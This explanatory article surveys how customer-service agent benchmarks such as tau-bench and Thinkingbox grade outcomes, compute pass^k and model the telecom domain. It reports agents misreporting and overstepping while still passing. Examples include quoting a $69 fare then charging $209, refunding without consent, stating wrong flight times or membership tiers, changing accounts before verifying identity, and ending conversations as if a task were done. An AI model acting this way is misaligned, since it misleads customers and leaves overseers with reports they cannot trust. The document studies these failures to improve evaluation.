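- The prices, times and other details it gave came from its tools.
- It respected the customer's stated wishes.
- It answered every direct question.

A single breach changes a run's grade to 0. The table shows the percentage of runs that pass before and after this stricter test is applied. It also shows both figures for pass^4, which requires a task to succeed in all four trials.

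| Agent and domain | Passed | Passed cleanly | pass^4 | Clean pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79 | 58 | 58 | 24 |
| Kimi, retail | 61 | 27 | 31 | 4 |
| Mistral, retail | 68 | 16 | 46 | 3 |
| GPT-5, airline | 60 | 44 | 44 | 18 |
| Kimi, airline | 48 | 30 | 28 | 6 |
| Mistral, airline | 40 | 9 | 18 | 2 |

About 27% of GPT-5's passes contained a violation, compared with 78% of Mistral's airline passes. Cao and colleagues call such passes "corrupt successes". In retail, Mistral beat Kimi on the ordinary score but fell behind it on the stricter one. The drop in pass^4 is especially steep because a violation in any one of the four runs fails the task.

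Sharma and colleagues used a method that extracts rules from the agent's prompt and checks runs against them. They found at least one violation in 48 of 58 fully rewarded runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one of these, a customer with seven flight reservations suspected that she had booked some by mistake. Claude found the clashes and cancelled the two reservations she chose. But it broke the airline's policy by writing to her and calling a tool in the same message, which it did four times, and by remarking that her itinerary "now makes more sense". It also didn't look up the reservations again to check that the cancellations had gone through, which departed only from a plan that a language model had predicted for the task.

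Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present software that blocks forbidden tool calls. In an appendix, they audit 1,368 retail trials run without this software, in which Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each attempted 114 tasks four times. They looked for breaches of two rules that grading doesn't cover. An agent must identify the customer before it looks anything up, and it must not change an order's address after changing its items.

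In 17 trials, the agent looked up products before identifying the customer, and 13 of those trials passed. In 11 trials, it changed the address too late or in the same batch of calls as the items, and nine of those passed. At most 22 passing trials, or 1.6% of the total, therefore contained at least one of these violations. Palumbo and colleagues also noticed two passing runs in which the agent changed an address without asking for confirmation.

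### Which violations would harm a customer?

If the agent submits exactly the return the customer asked for, failing to get a "yes" first does no harm. The confirmation rule protects customers when the agent has misunderstood them, and a run with such a misunderstanding will often fail the database check too.

A worse violation occurs when the customer confirms one thing and the agent does another. One simulated customer, Omar Rossi, wanted to move from basic economy to economy. Mistral estimated the new fare without looking it up and told him that the upgrade would cost $69. He agreed, and the airline's system charged his gift card $209, which was $140 more than he had agreed to pay. The run passed because the upgrade was the expected outcome and the system had calculated the correct charge.

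Kimi twice offered to refund a customer with a travel certificate, which the airline's software doesn't allow. When the tool rejected the certificate, Kimi sent the refund to a gift card without asking. One refund was for $2,580. The harm is less clear here because that customer's instruction says he is happy with a refund to the original payment method, which was the gift card. Asking him again would have taken one more message and probably changed nothing.

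Steps in the wrong order were mostly harmless in the retail audit. If the agent changes the address after the items, the customer still gets the right items at the right address. The early product lookups only opened the store's catalogue, which contains no personal data. But the order matters a lot when an agent changes an account before verifying the customer's identity, as o4-mini did in some of the runs that Sharma and colleagues examined. A stranger could then redirect someone's parcel.

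False statements are harder to catch because the database doesn't record what the agent says. Cao and colleagues list 178 violations in passing airline runs. Of these, 95 are false or unsupported statements about the rules or the customer's data, and 50 involve breaking the policy. In one run, Kimi told a customer that his connecting flight left at 5 p.m., when the tool had returned 11 p.m. He would have reached Philadelphia at midnight, hours later than he expected.

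Some false statements could cost the company money. A customer named Mei Brown claimed to be a gold member, and GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member. It still described her as a "Gold member" when it transferred her to a human colleague, who might then have granted compensation she wasn't due.

Kimi also passed the task in which Raj Sanchez wants to cancel a trip from Philadelphia to LaGuardia. It opened three of his five reservations, but not the one he was asking about. It mistook a trip from Newark to Orlando for the right one and transferred him to a human. It passed because the task required no change to the records. The same is true of four of the other seven cases that the researchers describe in detail. Palumbo and colleagues explain that airline grades in tau2-bench depend only on the final database and the required facts, so a written goal such as "the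 agent should refuse" has no effect on the score.

Skipping the calculator does harm only if the sum is wrong. Sharma and colleagues found 11 cases in which Claude added figures in its message instead of calling the required tool. In their example, it correctly added $248 and $259 to get $507. But Mistral quoted one airline customer a total of $282 when the prices from its tools came to $542. An agent can pass despite an error like this unless the task lists the total as a required fact.

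### How reliable are the counts?

Cao and colleagues checked their judge in three ways. GPT-5 had flagged 171 harmful or forbidden actions, and in 155 of those cases the agent had made a call that was missing from the answer key. This is weak confirmation, because a legitimate call that the task's designers didn't foresee would also be missing. The researchers then read 150 other judgements and agreed with 134 of them. They also read all 131 airline runs that the judge had marked as corrupt successes and confirmed 124.

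These checks mainly show that the judge raised few false alarms. They provide little evidence about violations it missed, so the true rates could be higher. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, which had the best results. If it flagged its own violations less readily, reading only the flagged runs would not reveal this.

Some of the confirmed violations are also minor or doubtful. One is Kimi's statement that basic economy tickets can't be modified, which omits that customers can still pay for a higher cabin. Another is Mistral's statement that a customer can add insurance only when booking, which is what the policy says. When GPT-5 refused on those grounds in the same task, the researchers described the refusal as correct.

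The researchers make a similar mistake in Rossi's case when they write that Mistral invented a previous price of $131, citing the $161 he had paid. The new fare was $340 and the tool charged the difference of $209, so the old fare must have been $131. The other $30 was probably travel insurance, which costs $30. Neither mistake changes the overall count, since both runs contained more serious violations.

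Sharma and colleagues tested their judge, GPT-5 mini, on a much smaller sample. Human annotators reviewed 13 telecom evaluations it had flagged and found no false alarms. This is encouraging, but a judge whose flags were wrong a fifth of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 13 right. The researchers also chose runs for a mix of tasks and outcomes, so 83% is not an estimate for all of Claude's passing runs.

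The rules were also strict. Of the 723 violations in Claude's runs, 62% were for writing to the customer while calling a tool, and many of the 48 flagged runs may contain no violation more serious than that.

The retail audit needs much less judgement, because the order of the tool calls shows whether an agent broke either of the two rules it covers. It doesn't check any other rules, so its count of violations is a minimum.

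| Study | What counted as a violation | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Failing any of six broad conditions | Transcripts, judged by GPT-5 | 27–78% of passing runs |
| Sharma and colleagues | Breaking any extracted rule or departing from a predicted plan | Transcripts, judged by GPT-5 mini | 83% of passing runs |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Breaking either of two retail rules | Order of tool calls | At most 1.6% of all trials |

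Violations can be common simply because there are many rules. For the airline run with the duplicate bookings, Sharma and colleagues extracted 104 rules about the agent's messages and the order of its steps. If an agent had a 99% chance of obeying each rule, independently of the others, it would still break at least one in about 65% of runs.

The retail audit shows the same effect. The retail and airline policies both allow only one tool call at a time. Palumbo and colleagues measured violations of this rule separately from the audit and found that the models broke it in 20.6% of the retail turns in which they called tools, and in 34.5% of the airline ones. Including the rule in the audit would have greatly raised the violation rate, even though the agents would have treated customers no differently.

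The studies also tested different agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is much older than the three models in the retail audit, and nobody has applied all three methods to the same runs. The studies therefore show that some passing runs contain violations, including serious ones, but they don't give a single rate that a company could use.

### The case for grading outcomes

Yao and colleagues chose to grade outcomes because two good runs of the same task can look very different. An agent may ask for a booking number or find it in the customer's profile, and it may explain the fare rules before or after searching for flights. Normally, customers would have to judge whether the agent solved the problem, and experts whether it followed the rules. Tasks with a single correct outcome can be graded without these human judges.

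Even outcome grading can mark a good solution as a failure. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a tau2-bench flight task by using a loophole in the policy that gave the customer a better result. Grading the procedure would require deciding whether using the loophole broke the rules, and reasonable people could disagree about that.

Outcome grading also catches many of the most serious violations, such as forbidden cancellations. *NOMOS* (2026) describes software that turns written policies into checks on tool calls. When the software blocked forbidden calls in the airline domain, agents completed more tasks and did so more consistently. Their scores didn't fall on tasks where it blocked nothing. The improvement is evidence that breaking these rules had been lowering the agents' grades.

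The rule-enforcing software produced no such gain in retail under the ordinary grade. The researchers then stopped counting passes in which the agent had broken a rule that the software enforces. On this measure, the software improved retail results if the customer had to confirm every action separately, but made no clear difference if one "yes" could cover several changes. The same runs can therefore support two conclusions, depending on how strictly one reads a rule as simple as asking for confirmation.

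Cost is a weaker argument for outcome grading than it was in 2024. Sharma and colleagues spent about two cents and just over two minutes checking each run, little compared with the cost of the conversation itself. Consistency is a better argument for outcome grading, because they didn't measure how much their judge's scores would change if it graded the same run again.

The outcome grade is a sound measure of whether the agent made the right changes, and in the airline domain it also measures a good deal of rule-following. Its main weakness is that an agent can tell the customer almost anything and still pass, as long as it includes a few required facts.

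### What a combined grade would require

The simplest improvement is to report two results for each run. *CXBench* (2026), a test of customer-service agents in regulated businesses, does this. When a bank customer disputes a payment, one check tests whether the agent filed the dispute for the right transaction, and another tests whether it gave the required disclosures and followed the required steps before filing.

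Neither result can replace the other. *OpenClawBench* (2026), which labels faults in recorded agent runs, warns against treating every failed run as evidence of bad conduct, since ambiguous instructions or an unavailable tool can also cause a task to fail.

Someone also has to turn the policy into rules that a grader can apply. A program can check many of these rules, such as whether the agent identified the customer before changing an order. A language model or a person has to judge others, such as whether the agent described the cancellation rules accurately. Sharma and colleagues suggest that policy documents separate rules an agent must obey from advice it may ignore. At present, the rule about using the calculator looks as binding as the rule about checking a customer's identity.

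For *PolicyGuide* (2026), two researchers separately wrote procedural checks for telecom tasks and then reconciled their versions. The checks covered steps such as identifying the customer, diagnosing the fault before trying to fix it and getting consent. A standard agent solved the problem and met every applicable check in 17.5% of 160 runs, compared with 56.2% for the paper's proposed system. These figures include runs that failed on the outcome, so they aren't comparable with the rates of violations in passing runs. Writing the checks also requires some of the expert work that outcome grading was meant to avoid.

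The grade should also reflect how serious a violation is. *PROBE* (2026), a system that looks for policy breaches by tool-using agents, weights violations by severity and removes duplicates. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their all-or-nothing test treats an incomplete remark about cabin upgrades the same as an unapproved $140 charge. Removing duplicates matters because one mistake can break several rules at once. Sharma and colleagues found that their method could penalize an agent twice for the same message.

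Finally, the judge needs a better test than it has had so far. People should read runs it cleared as well as runs it flagged, preferably without knowing its verdict. The judge should be a different model from the agent, and it should grade some runs several times to show how stable its verdicts are.

In Rossi's case, a combined grade would record a correct outcome and a serious procedural violation. To find the violation, the grader would have to compare the $69 in the agent's last message before his "yes" with the $209 in the tool's reply. A program can read the $209 directly from the records, but a language model would probably have to find the $69, because it is in ordinary prose in a message that may quote several other prices.

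## What does pass^k measure, and how is it computed?

Yao and colleagues define pass^k, or "pass hat k", as the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent trials of a task, averaged over the tasks. At k = 1 it equals the ordinary success rate, which is their main score. As k grows, pass^k either stays the same or falls.

The name is adapted from an older measure, pass@k ("pass at k"), the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds. Researchers use pass@k for models that write code, where one success is often enough because a programmer can ask for ten versions of a function, run the tests and keep one that works. An airline can't handle a booking by trial and error, because a failed attempt may already have cancelled the customer's flight.

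### Estimating the two measures

An agent's true chance of success on a task is unknown, so researchers run the task n times and count the successes, c. Yao and colleagues give these estimates:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. C(c, k) is 0 if the agent had fewer than k successes.

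There are C(n, k) ways to pick k of the n recorded trials, and C(c, k) of these picks contain only successes, so the first formula gives the fraction of picks in which every trial succeeded. Each pick is a set of k independent trials, so this fraction is an unbiased estimate of the true chance that k trials all succeed. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times, the fraction would average out to that chance.

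The pass@k formula counts the picks that contain only failures. There are C(n − c, k) of these, and every other pick includes at least one success.

Suppose an agent passes a task in six of eight trials:

| k | pass^k | pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 15/28 = 0.54 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 15/70 = 0.21 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 |

Only two of the eight trials failed, so any four include at least two successes, and pass@4 is 1. A set of eight includes both failures, so pass^8 is 0.

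The simpler method of raising the observed success rate to the power k overestimates pass^k on average. For example, 0.75 to the fourth power is 0.32, well above the 0.21 that the counting formula gives. Suppose an agent has a 0.5 chance of passing a task and attempts it twice. The true chance of two successes is 0.25. The observed success rate will be 0, 0.5 or 1, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, so its square averages 0.375. The counting formula gives 1 if both trials succeed and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.25.

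### What the curve reveals

Two agents can have the same success rate but very different reliability. In the table, one agent always solves the same half of the tasks and always fails the rest. The other has a 50% chance of solving each task.

| Agent | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^4 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same half | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Solves every task half the time | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.004 |

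Most agents fall between these extremes. If p is the agent's chance of success on a given task, pass^k is the average of p^k over all the tasks. For k = 2, this equals the square of pass^1 plus the variance of p, so pass^k falls more slowly as k grows if the agent's chances differ more from task to task. The lowest pass^k can be is pass^1 raised to the power k, which it equals when every task is equally hard for the agent.

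GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks in 2024. If it had been equally likely to complete each task, its pass^8 would have been 0.61^8, or about 2%. Yao and colleagues report roughly 25%, so its failures were concentrated in some of the tasks. An agent that always solved a quarter of the tasks and had a 48% chance on each of the others would match both figures, though many other combinations would too. Yao and colleagues also charted GPT-4 Turbo's success rate on each retail task over at least 40 trials, and found tasks at every level of difficulty.

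The 25% figure is the chance that eight customers with the *same* request would all get the right result. If their requests were instead drawn at random from the retail tasks, the chance would be 2%, because each new customer may bring a task that is hard for GPT-4o.

A company can predict how many customers an agent will fail from pass^1 alone. An agent with a 61% success rate fails 39 customers in 100, however its failures are distributed. Pass^k at higher values of k helps the company decide how to handle those failures. If the agent always fails the same requests, the company can send those to human staff and leave the rest to the agent. This doesn't work if the agent occasionally fails every kind of request, because no group of requests is safe to leave to it.

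A level curve isn't always a good sign, however, because tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing raise pass^k at every k.

### What changes between trials

Trials of the same task differ only in what the two models write. A setting called temperature controls how random their word choices are. In the original experiments, Yao and colleagues set it to 1 for the simulated user and 0 for the agent, so most of the variation came from the user. GPT-4o's curve therefore mainly shows how well it handled the same request when the user phrased it differently.

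Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove all variation in the agent's behavior. Tiny rounding differences, which depend on how busy the server is, can make a model choose a different word, and that may change the rest of the conversation.

Pass^k measures how repeatable an agent's success is within one scenario. A high pass^8 on Mei Davis's task would show that an agent can handle her return repeatedly, but not how it would do if she wanted to return two bottles or if the store renamed one of its tools. Testing that kind of robustness requires changing the scenario.

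### Reliability beyond repeated success

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, treat repeatability as only one part of reliability. They compared safety standards from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and arrived at four dimensions, which they measure with twelve metrics:

| Dimension | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and use similar resources |
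| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds after tool failures, changes in data formats or rewording of the task |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks set constraints, and how much harm that does |

One study tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on GAIA and on 26 airline tasks from tau-bench that an outside audit had found free of errors. Each model ran each task five times, at temperature 0 or, for reasoning models, at the default settings.

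Their measure of outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the share of the five runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent passes every run, 0.36 if it passes four and 0.04 if it passes three. Expanding the square gives 1 − 4(pass^1 − pass^2), where pass^2 is the shortcut estimate, so the score depends on how much pass^k drops from k = 1 to k = 2.

Unlike pass^k, this measure gives a perfect score to an agent that fails a task all five times. That separates consistency from ability, since a low pass^k can mean either that an agent is erratic or that it can't do the task. But it complicates the paper's finding that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public results page, attributes this to larger models having more ways to solve a task. Part of the effect may be that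 weaker models fail more consistently.

Reliability on tau-bench improved moderately over 24 months of model releases, while on GAIA it barely improved. Outcome consistency stayed low, even for the newest models. Agents were more consistent in the kinds of actions they took than in the order they took them. Recent models were better at estimating their own chances of success and broke fewer constraints. The most common violations were wrong amounts of money, such as incorrect charges and refunds.

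Pass^k does not measure how well an agent handles tool failures, changes in data format or rewording of a task. Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and in separate runs they changed the names and formats of the data that tools return. Most models did nearly as well as before. The researchers also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task. The models differed much more on this test, and some lost accuracy even though the meaning was the same.

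With 26 tasks, each task is worth almost four percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. The researchers also used only one agent design for each benchmark. They warn that temperature 0 may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the highest accuracy.

They also answer the objection that reliability needs no separate measure because a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway. They accept this for a model that never fails, but current models are far from that. The range of possible pass^k values supports their answer. An agent with a 99% success rate must have a pass^8 of at least 92%. At 90%, its pass^8 could be anywhere from 43% to 90%, so the success rate alone is a poor guide to how often the agent can repeat its successes.

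### Twenty trials per task in Thinkingbox

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran far more trials than earlier studies of this kind, with 18 models attempting each of their benchmark's 507 tasks 20 times. They built Thinkingbox, software in which an agent talks to a simulated user and changes business records, as in tau-bench. The tasks are set at five fictional organisations: an online store, a hotel company, a car insurer, and the internal help desks of a bank and a consulting firm.

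In one task, a traveller asks for a quiet room. The agent has to find out the booking reference and learn that the room should be away from lifts and ice machines. To pass, it must add the preference to the booking, close the support ticket with the right status, and tell the traveller that the hotel can't guarantee the room. A language model checks whether the agent's final message says this. Only 30 of the 507 tasks include such a check, and the others are graded entirely on the final database state.

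According to the abstract, Claude Opus 5 scored 66.5% on pass^1 and 47.5% on pass^20, while Kimi-K3 dropped from 57.4% to 17.6%. The table lists these percentages and those for two OpenAI models. It also shows how many tasks each model passed in all 20 trials and how many it passed in only some.

| Model | pass^1 | Published pass^20 | Passed all 20 trials | pass@20 | Tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
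| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 79.1 | 160 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4 | 30.6 | 25.2 | 91.1 | 334 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 46.9 | 45.6 | 71.0 | 129 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4 | 17.6 | 13.4 | 93.9 | 408 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same success rate, but Astra passed 231 tasks on every attempt and Kimi-K3 only 68. Astra also failed every attempt on 147 tasks, compared with 31 for Kimi-K3. A company could give Astra the kinds of request it always gets right and leave the rest to its staff, but it would find few such requests to give Kimi-K3.

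The published pass^20 figures don't all use the same method. When n and k are both 20, the unbiased estimate is the share of tasks that the agent passed every time. Li and colleagues instead raised each task's success rate to the power 20, so a task with 19 successes counts as 0.36 rather than 0. They did this because the unbiased estimate gives no credit for tasks with fewer than k successes, which makes it harder to distinguish between weak models. But the published figure for Opus 5 is exactly the share of tasks it always passed. Raising success rates to the power 20 could give that result only if hardly any of the 160 tasks that Opus 5 sometimes passed and sometimes failed had 17 or more successes. That is unlikely, so the researchers probably used the unbiased estimate for this model.

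Kimi-K3's 13.4% is the figure comparable to Opus 5's 47.5%, so the gap is wider than it appears in the abstract. The choice of method also explains why GPT-5.4's pass^20 is about 25% in Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, an earlier post about the same benchmark, but 31% in the paper. Using a lower k, such as 5, would have distinguished the weaker models from one another without the bias.

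To benefit from a high pass@20, a company would have to notice when the agent fails and let it try again. Li and colleagues found that in 81% of 79,853 failed trials, the agent had changed some records and then ended the conversation as if it had finished. The customer would have seen nothing wrong, and a second attempt would have started with the altered records.

### Cost and the choice of k

Every extra trial costs as much as the first. At 2024 prices, one trial of a retail task cost $0.61 for the agent and the simulated user together. Running all 115 retail tasks once therefore cost about $70, and running the eight trials per task needed for pass^8 cost about $560. Yao and colleagues put the cost of one trial per task at around $200, but that figure better fits three trials per task, the minimum they used for their main results.

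Thinkingbox required each model to complete 10,140 trials. Based on the average token counts in the paper, Opus 5 processed about 4 billion tokens, mainly because a model processes the conversation and the tool descriptions again at every turn.

Many researchers therefore stop at four trials. Cao and colleagues reported pass^4 for the retail and airline tasks, and pass^4 is also the usual figure for the banking tasks in tau3-bench. A small k makes it harder to tell a good agent from a very good one. The table shows the percent chance that an agent succeeds in every trial of a single task.

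| Chance of success in one trial | 4 trials | 8 trials | 20 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 96 | 92 | 82 |
| 95 | 81 | 66 | 36 |
| 90 | 66 | 43 | 12 |

Running more than k trials per task also makes the estimate less sensitive to a single failure. If the number of trials, n, equals k, each task scores either 0 or 1, so one failure gives a 0 even to a task the agent nearly always solves. With eight trials, a task with one failure still has a pass^4 of 0.5.

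No practical number of trials can show that an agent will always succeed. If it passes a task 20 times out of 20, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at a 95% confidence level. At that rate, a company that gets thousands of similar requests a day would see hundreds of failures a day.

Extra trials also can't make up for a shortage of tasks. Even with 507 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 5's pass^20 runs from 43% to 52%. Astra's interval is nearly the same, so the test doesn't show which of the two is more reliable. With the 50 tasks in tau-bench's airline domain, the interval would be about three times as wide.

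Toloka's *Kimi K3 solves the task once. Not five times in a row* shows how much repeated trials can change a ranking. Kimi K3 ranked fourth on a public index of agents but 19th out of 40 on Toloka's own business tasks. Toloka attributes the lower rank to the model's inconsistency and ranks the steadier GLM-5.2 higher. Outsiders can't check the result because Toloka keeps its tasks private, but it is supported by Kimi K3's results on Thinkingbox, whose tasks Toloka helped Microsoft build.

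### Failures that the agent didn't cause

Pass^k counts every failed trial against the agent, even when the simulated user caused the failure. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated user may miscalculate, lose track of a long conversation or stray from its instruction. In the desk-lamp run, the simulated user accepted a lamp as bright as the old one. In another trial, it might have chosen the dimmer lamp, and GPT-4o would have passed with the same offer.

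Such errors lower pass^k more as k grows. Suppose an agent never makes a mistake, but the simulated user's errors make a random 2% of trials fail. The agent's pass^1 would be 98%, its pass^8 85% and its pass^20 67%. If the errors instead made every trial fail on 2% of the tasks and affected no other tasks, pass^k would be 98% for every k.

Technical faults have the same effect. Li and colleagues count a trial as a failure if the connection to the model fails or the test software crashes. In a sample of 9,157 conversations, 63 ended in a technical error. If all trials had errors at that rate, an otherwise perfect agent would fail at least one of 20 trials on about 13% of tasks. Researchers could avoid this by repeating any trial that ends in a technical error.

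The simulated user's mistakes are harder to remove, because someone has to read the conversations to find them. Li and colleagues had two language models check 19,390 of the simulated user's replies for invented or contradictory facts. The models flagged 6.3% of the replies, but human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags in a sample. The flagged share ranged from 0.4% in conversations with Qwen3.6-27B to 23.9% in those with GPT-5.2, so the simulated user's mistakes may hurt some agents more than others.

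Discarding only the failed trials in which the simulated user made a mistake would bias the result in the agent's favour. A user's mistake can also help the agent pass, for example if the user drops a request that the agent would have handled badly. Researchers would have to check the successful trials too, and replace every trial in which the user departed from its instruction.

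## What changes in telecom, where the user also operates tools?

In the retail and airline domains, the agent can make every change the customer needs. In telecom support, the customer has to make some changes. When a customer's phone loses its signal, the company's representative can check whether the bill is paid and the line is active, but only the customer can see that the phone is in airplane mode and turn airplane mode off.

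Barres and colleagues built the telecom domain of tau2-bench around *dual control*, meaning that both the agent and the simulated user have tools that change a shared world. The agent works on the company's records and the user works on a simulated phone. To pass, the agent usually has to diagnose a device it can't inspect and get the user to repair it.

### The tools on each side

The phone company has only four customers, nine lines and five plans. Most of the variety comes from the settings on the user's phone, so the user has more than twice as many tools as the agent.

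| | Read tools | Write tools | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 7 | 6 | Look up a customer or line, enable roaming, add data |
| Simulated user | 15 | 15 | Run a speed test, switch airplane mode on or off, reboot the phone |

The agent's policy document describes 14 checks and 14 fixes that the user can do on their phone. The other two user tools appear to be the ones for viewing and paying a bill, which the document mentions separately.

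Some repairs require both the agent and the user to act. A user travelling abroad gets mobile data only if roaming is enabled both on the line, which the agent controls, and on the phone, which the user controls. Restoring a line suspended over an unpaid bill takes more steps. The agent checks that the bill is overdue and sends a payment request. The user opens the request and pays, the agent confirms the payment and lifts the suspension, and the user reboots the phone. If the line's contract has also expired, the agent is not allowed to lift the suspension even after the user has paid.

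As in the airline domain, the code doesn't enforce some of the rules, so the agent has to apply them itself. For instance, the tool that sends a payment request doesn't check whether the bill is overdue.

### The formal model

Yao and colleagues modelled tau-bench as a problem with one decision-maker, the agent, and treated the user as part of the hidden situation. Telecom has two parties who act. Barres and colleagues therefore use a *decentralised* partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model for several decision-makers who each see only part of a shared situation. It has seven parts:

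| Part | What it contains | Telecom example |
|---|---|---|
| States, S | The company's records, the phone and the history so far | The line is active and airplane mode is on |
| Actions, A_i | The tool calls and messages available to player i | The agent enables roaming, or the user reboots the phone |
| Observations, O_i | What player i sees after an action | The user sees the status bar, and the agent reads the user's description of it |
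| Transition function, T | How an action changes the state and what the players then see | Switching off airplane mode changes the phone and its status bar |
| Reward, R | A score between 0 and 1 for the state | 1 if the phone has service again |
| Instructions, U | The user's scenario and the agent's policy | "Your phone shows 'No Service'" |
| Messages, M | Everything the two can write to each other | "Is airplane mode on?" |

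The state divides into the world and a log of everything that has happened, and the world divides again into the two databases:

S = S_world ⊗ S_history

S_world = S_db,agent ⊗ S_db,user

The transition function takes a state and an action, and returns a new state and new observations:

T: S × A → S × O

Only one player acts at a time. An action on one database can affect the other. For example, if the agent enables roaming on a line, the customer's phone can then connect abroad.

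Researchers normally use this kind of model to find the best joint strategy for all the players. Here the benchmark tests only the agent. Although both players formally share a reward, the simulated user follows instructions and doesn't have to solve the problem.

### Keeping the user from solving the problem alone

A user with 30 tools could try them one after another until the phone worked. To prevent this, Barres and colleagues gave the user less information and less initiative than the agent. The user's instruction describes the symptom and when to consider the problem solved, but not the cause. The phone's tools return short, readable results such as "Airplane Mode is now OFF", without advice on what to do next.

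The user's prompt adds several restrictions. The user may call a tool only when the agent asks for it, and must refuse to do several things at once. If a request is unclear, the user should ask what to do. The user must also withhold information until the agent asks for it, and not invent the result of a check. The agent can't see the user's tool calls or their results, only what the user writes about them.

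These restrictions are instructions to a language model, which can fail to follow them. A simulated user that has just read that airplane mode is on could switch it off without being told to, and the test would credit the agent with the fix.

Conversely, the simulated user can claim to have done something it hasn't. Sierra's launch post said that tying the user to the phone's real state would prevent such contradictions. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) describes a telecom run in which the simulated user, played by the small model Gemma-26B, said that it was turning off airplane mode but never called the tool. The phone stayed in airplane mode, yet the run still passed. An agent can catch this only by asking the user to check again, as a human representative might after hearing "I've done that".

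Even so, Barres and colleagues found fewer simulated-user errors in telecom than in retail or airline.

### How the generator builds a task

Language models wrote much of the telecom domain. They drafted a description of the business, then code for its records, its tools and the simulated phone, along with tests for that code. The researchers corrected the code by hand until it passed the tests.

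The task generator combines small problems, or *subtasks*, each with three kinds of function:

- An *initialisation function* creates the fault, for example by turning airplane mode on.
- A *solution function* repairs it. This has to be a tool that the agent or the user actually has.
- An *assertion function* checks a condition that must hold at the end, such as that the phone has service.

Barres and colleagues sorted the subtasks into 15 groups, placing in the same group any faults that exclude one another or are alternatives. The generator picks at most one subtask from each group and combines their functions. If one group contains only "airplane mode is on" and another contains two SIM-card faults, there are 2 × 3 = 6 possible combinations, including one in which nothing is wrong. The 15 groups, spread over three kinds of complaint, gave the generator enough combinations to produce 2,285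 tasks.

The 114 standard tasks balance the kind of complaint and the number of subtasks.

| Complaint | Tasks | Subtasks per task | Average actions needed | Range of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No service | 29 | 2–5 | 2.3 | 1–8 |
| Mobile data missing or slow | 36 | 2–7 | 4.3 | 2–8 |
| Picture messages (MMS) fail | 49 | 2–9 | 6.0 | 2–12 |

A subtask can need more than one action. For example, the user has to reboot the phone after resetting its network access settings. The tasks with fewer actions than subtasks are presumably those that should end in a transfer.

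Before accepting a task, the program creates the faults, applies the solution functions and checks that every assertion then holds. It also checks that the problem persists until the last solution function has run. This removes much of the manual work that went into the retail and airline tasks.

The check proves that a solution exists, but not that an agent could find it from the policy document. To address this, Barres and colleagues had language models write the troubleshooting manual from the finished tasks and their solutions. The manual therefore covers the faults the agent will meet, whereas real support staff also get calls about undocumented problems.

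### A task with two faults

One of the standard tasks combines airplane mode with a loose SIM card. The customer, John Smith, calls because his phone has been showing "No Service" for a few hours. The generator assembles the task from these pieces:

| Function | What it does |
|---|---|
| `turn_airplane_mode_on` | Creates the first fault |
| `unseat_sim_card` | Creates the second fault |
| `toggle_airplane_mode` | Repairs the first fault |
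| `reseat_sim_card` | Repairs the second fault |
| `assert_service_status` | Passes if the status is "connected" |

Another initialisation function gives the phone Smith's name and number. There are four possible states, depending on which repairs the user has made:

| Repairs made | Airplane mode | SIM card | Service | Assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | On | Loose | None | Fails |
| Airplane mode only | Off | Loose | None | Fails |
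| SIM card only | On | In place | None | Fails |
| Both | Off | In place | Connected | Passes |

If switching off airplane mode were enough to restore service, an agent could pass without finding the SIM fault. The task would count as a two-fault problem but test only one fault, so the generator would reject it.

In the published run, the agent asks the simulated user, Smith, to identify himself and looks up his account by phone number. It then asks whether airplane mode is on and whether he sees any signal bars. Smith runs a network check, which shows that airplane mode is on and that the SIM card is invalid. He reports only the airplane mode and the missing signal, since the agent hadn't asked about the SIM.

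The agent has the user switch off airplane mode, and asks about the SIM card only after he reports that there is still no signal. He runs a second check and reports that the phone doesn't recognise the card. In the manual, reseating is the fix for a card whose status is "Missing", and there is no entry for an invalid one. The agent suggests reseating it anyway, and the signal returns.

An agent can also do damage by repeating an instruction. The airplane-mode tool is a toggle, so if the agent has the user call it twice, the phone goes back into airplane mode. The final assertion would catch this.

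### The results in 2025

Barres and colleagues tested four models, with GPT-4.1 as the simulated user. Each model attempted every task four times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best telecom score, at 49%. GPT-4.1 completed 74% of the retail tasks and 56% of the airline tasks, but 34% of the telecom tasks.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) lists results for three of the four models:

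| Model | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74.0 | 56.0 | 34.0 |
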